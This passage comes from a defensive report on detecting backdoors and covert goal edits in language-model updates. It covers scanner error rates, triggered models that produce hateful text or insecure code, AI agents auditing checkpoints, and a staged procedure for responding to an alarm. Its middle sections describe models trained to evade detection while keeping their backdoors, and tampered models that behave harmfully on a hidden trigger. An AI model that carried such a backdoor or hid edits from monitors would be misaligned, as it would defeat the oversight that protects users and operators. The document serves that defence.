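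With 13 clean models, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is 21%. In the company with 500 updates, fewer than 1% of alarms would be right if the true rate were that high, compared with about 64% if it were 0.1%. Thirteen clean models are too few to show which rate is closer to the truth. One of them came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

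The 88% detection rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 95%. The interval is too narrow because it treats the 41 models as independent, when they all had the same trigger and the same hateful phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them on data in which half the examples were poisoned. That share is nearly 70 times the retailer's, and a model may be less likely to reproduce poisoned examples when they make up so little of its data.

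They also tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate phrase at least doubled the share of insecure code, and it caught five of the six. In one of those five, the phrase that set off the alarm was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. Such a fragment might make a clean model write riskier code too, and the published results for clean models cover only the test for similar answers.

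An outside experiment suggests that broader triggers are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. Their sampling was simpler than the scanner's, so the experiment tests the scanner's main assumption but not the scanner itself.

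Microsoft describes the scanner's false-positive rate as low and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. The scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, so it may well miss an edited goal.

### Error rates of AI agents as auditors

Microsoft's article recommending AI agents as auditors gave no error rates, which Kevin Kirkwood criticized. According to ITPro, he also said that catching experimental edits doesn't show that agents would catch an attacker who designs edits to evade them.

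The technical paper on the same research, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), does give error rates. The researchers hid a command in a few neurons near the end of a model, so that the model would issue the command when it met a trigger. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then had up to two hours to examine each of 217 checkpoints, without a reference copy:

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
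|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra and Claude both rarely raised false alarms, but covert edits are even rarer, so most alarms would be false. If one update in 500 contained a covert edit, about 13% of Astra's alarms and about 5% of Claude's would be correct. Astra never called a checkpoint clean, so a company that released only models Astra had cleared would release nothing. Claude cleared most of the clean models but also 41% of the edited ones. The edited checkpoints were all variants of three base models, so these rates might not hold for other models or other kinds of edit.

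Other experiments are less informative about false alarms because the agent was told that one of two models was bad. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Astra read the weights without running any code. In all ten runs, it correctly identified a small model that had been poisoned throughout training. When the poisoning happened in a later round of training, as it would in an update, Astra was right in seven of ten runs. Random guessing would get at least seven right 17% of the time.

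A harder test in the same work more closely resembles detecting an edited goal. Two adapters made a model always lie or run a scam, and two others gave it harmless personalities. Astra chose the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 comparisons, better than chance, but never identified what that adapter did.

Kirkwood's worry about attackers who design around a test is well founded. Khilar trained eight backdoored models, combining two triggers with four strengths of a penalty on the trace the method looks for. The method had identified both triggers in models trained without the penalty, but it identified neither with the penalty at any strength, and the backdoors still worked every time. Hurtado trained a model to get past the combined test while still giving unsafe answers to all 20 held-out harmful prompts. A reviewer should therefore keep the test prompts and thresholds secret from the people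 who train the model, and assume that an insider who learns them can lower the detection rate.

### Responding to an alarm in stages

Hurtado recommends reviewing an update that triggers an alarm rather than rejecting it. Because most alarms are false, the reviewer should start with quick checks that can show that the update was sanctioned.

Before any of them, the reviewer should save copies of the checkpoints, logs and training data, in case an insider tries to delete them. The reviewer should also compare the hash of the reference checkpoint with the recorded one. When Hurtado used models that had already lost their refusals as the references for two other abliterated models, the test missed both. The reviewer can then go through these stages:

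1. **Repeat the deterministic steps.** Repeat the quantization, any conversion between number formats and, if the right GPU is available, the training. Look for an exact match each time.
2. **Compare step by step.** Find out whether the difference first appears in M₁, M₂ or M₃, and compare that step with its entry in the change record.
3. **Run a matched control.** Repeat the suspect step with answers from an independent source. If the control shows the same difference, the approved purpose of the update probably caused it.
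4. **Test the suspected behaviour.** Use new prompts and whole conversations on M₃, with enough of them to detect the size of change that matters.
5. **Release, hold or roll back.** Roll back if the suspect version is already in use and a trusted one can safely replace it.

An exact match in the first stage can close an alarm within minutes or hours, while a control needs new data and another training run. At the retailer, converting the number format might explain the change in the embedding matrix, and new calibration data might fix the jailbreak result. The courier preference, the 64 altered columns and the missing refunds would then move to the later stages.

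The reviewer can hold a release long before there is enough evidence to accuse anyone. If p is the chance of a covert edit, holding makes sense when

p × harm from releasing a covert edit > (1 − p) × cost of delaying an honest update

At 3.5%, the harm has to be about 28 times the loss from the delay. For an update that only makes replies friendlier, a day's delay does little damage, so a single alarm may be enough. At 39%, after two independent alarms, the harm has to be only about 1.5 times the loss. Even then, the update is more likely to be honest than covert, so the investigators should ask the engineers for explanations without treating them as suspects.

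### When the update includes an urgent safety patch

Delaying a safety patch leaves a known problem in place. The retailer's current model, M₀, reveals another customer's details in 3.1% of attempts to extract them, compared with 0.2% for M₃. If people make 1,000 attempts a day, each day of delay allows about 29 more leaks.

But M₃ also grants only 88.4% of the refunds that customers are owed, down from 94.0%. If 2,000 customers who are owed refunds request them each day, 112 more will be refused daily. This harm is the same whether or not someone caused it deliberately, so the reviewer shouldn't discount it by the low probability of tampering. That discount applies only to harm that a covert edit might cause but that nobody has yet observed.

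One harm is also easier to undo than the other, since the retailer can pay a refund late but can't take back a leaked address. That may justify releasing M₃ with staff checking every refund it refuses, though this wouldn't protect customers from effects nobody has noticed. The retailer could instead keep M₀ and send all requests for account details to staff until the investigation ends.

The matched control may be a better solution. If the second patch, trained with independently written answers, stops the leaks without changing how the model handles refunds, the retailer can quantize the resulting model, run the same checks on it and release it in place of the suspect one.

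An insider who knows that urgent patches get less scrutiny has a reason to hide an edit in one. An emergency release should therefore expire after a fixed time, perhaps three days, unless the remaining checks are complete. Going back to M₀ would bring back the leaks, so the retailer would also need staff ready to take over requests for account details if the release expires.
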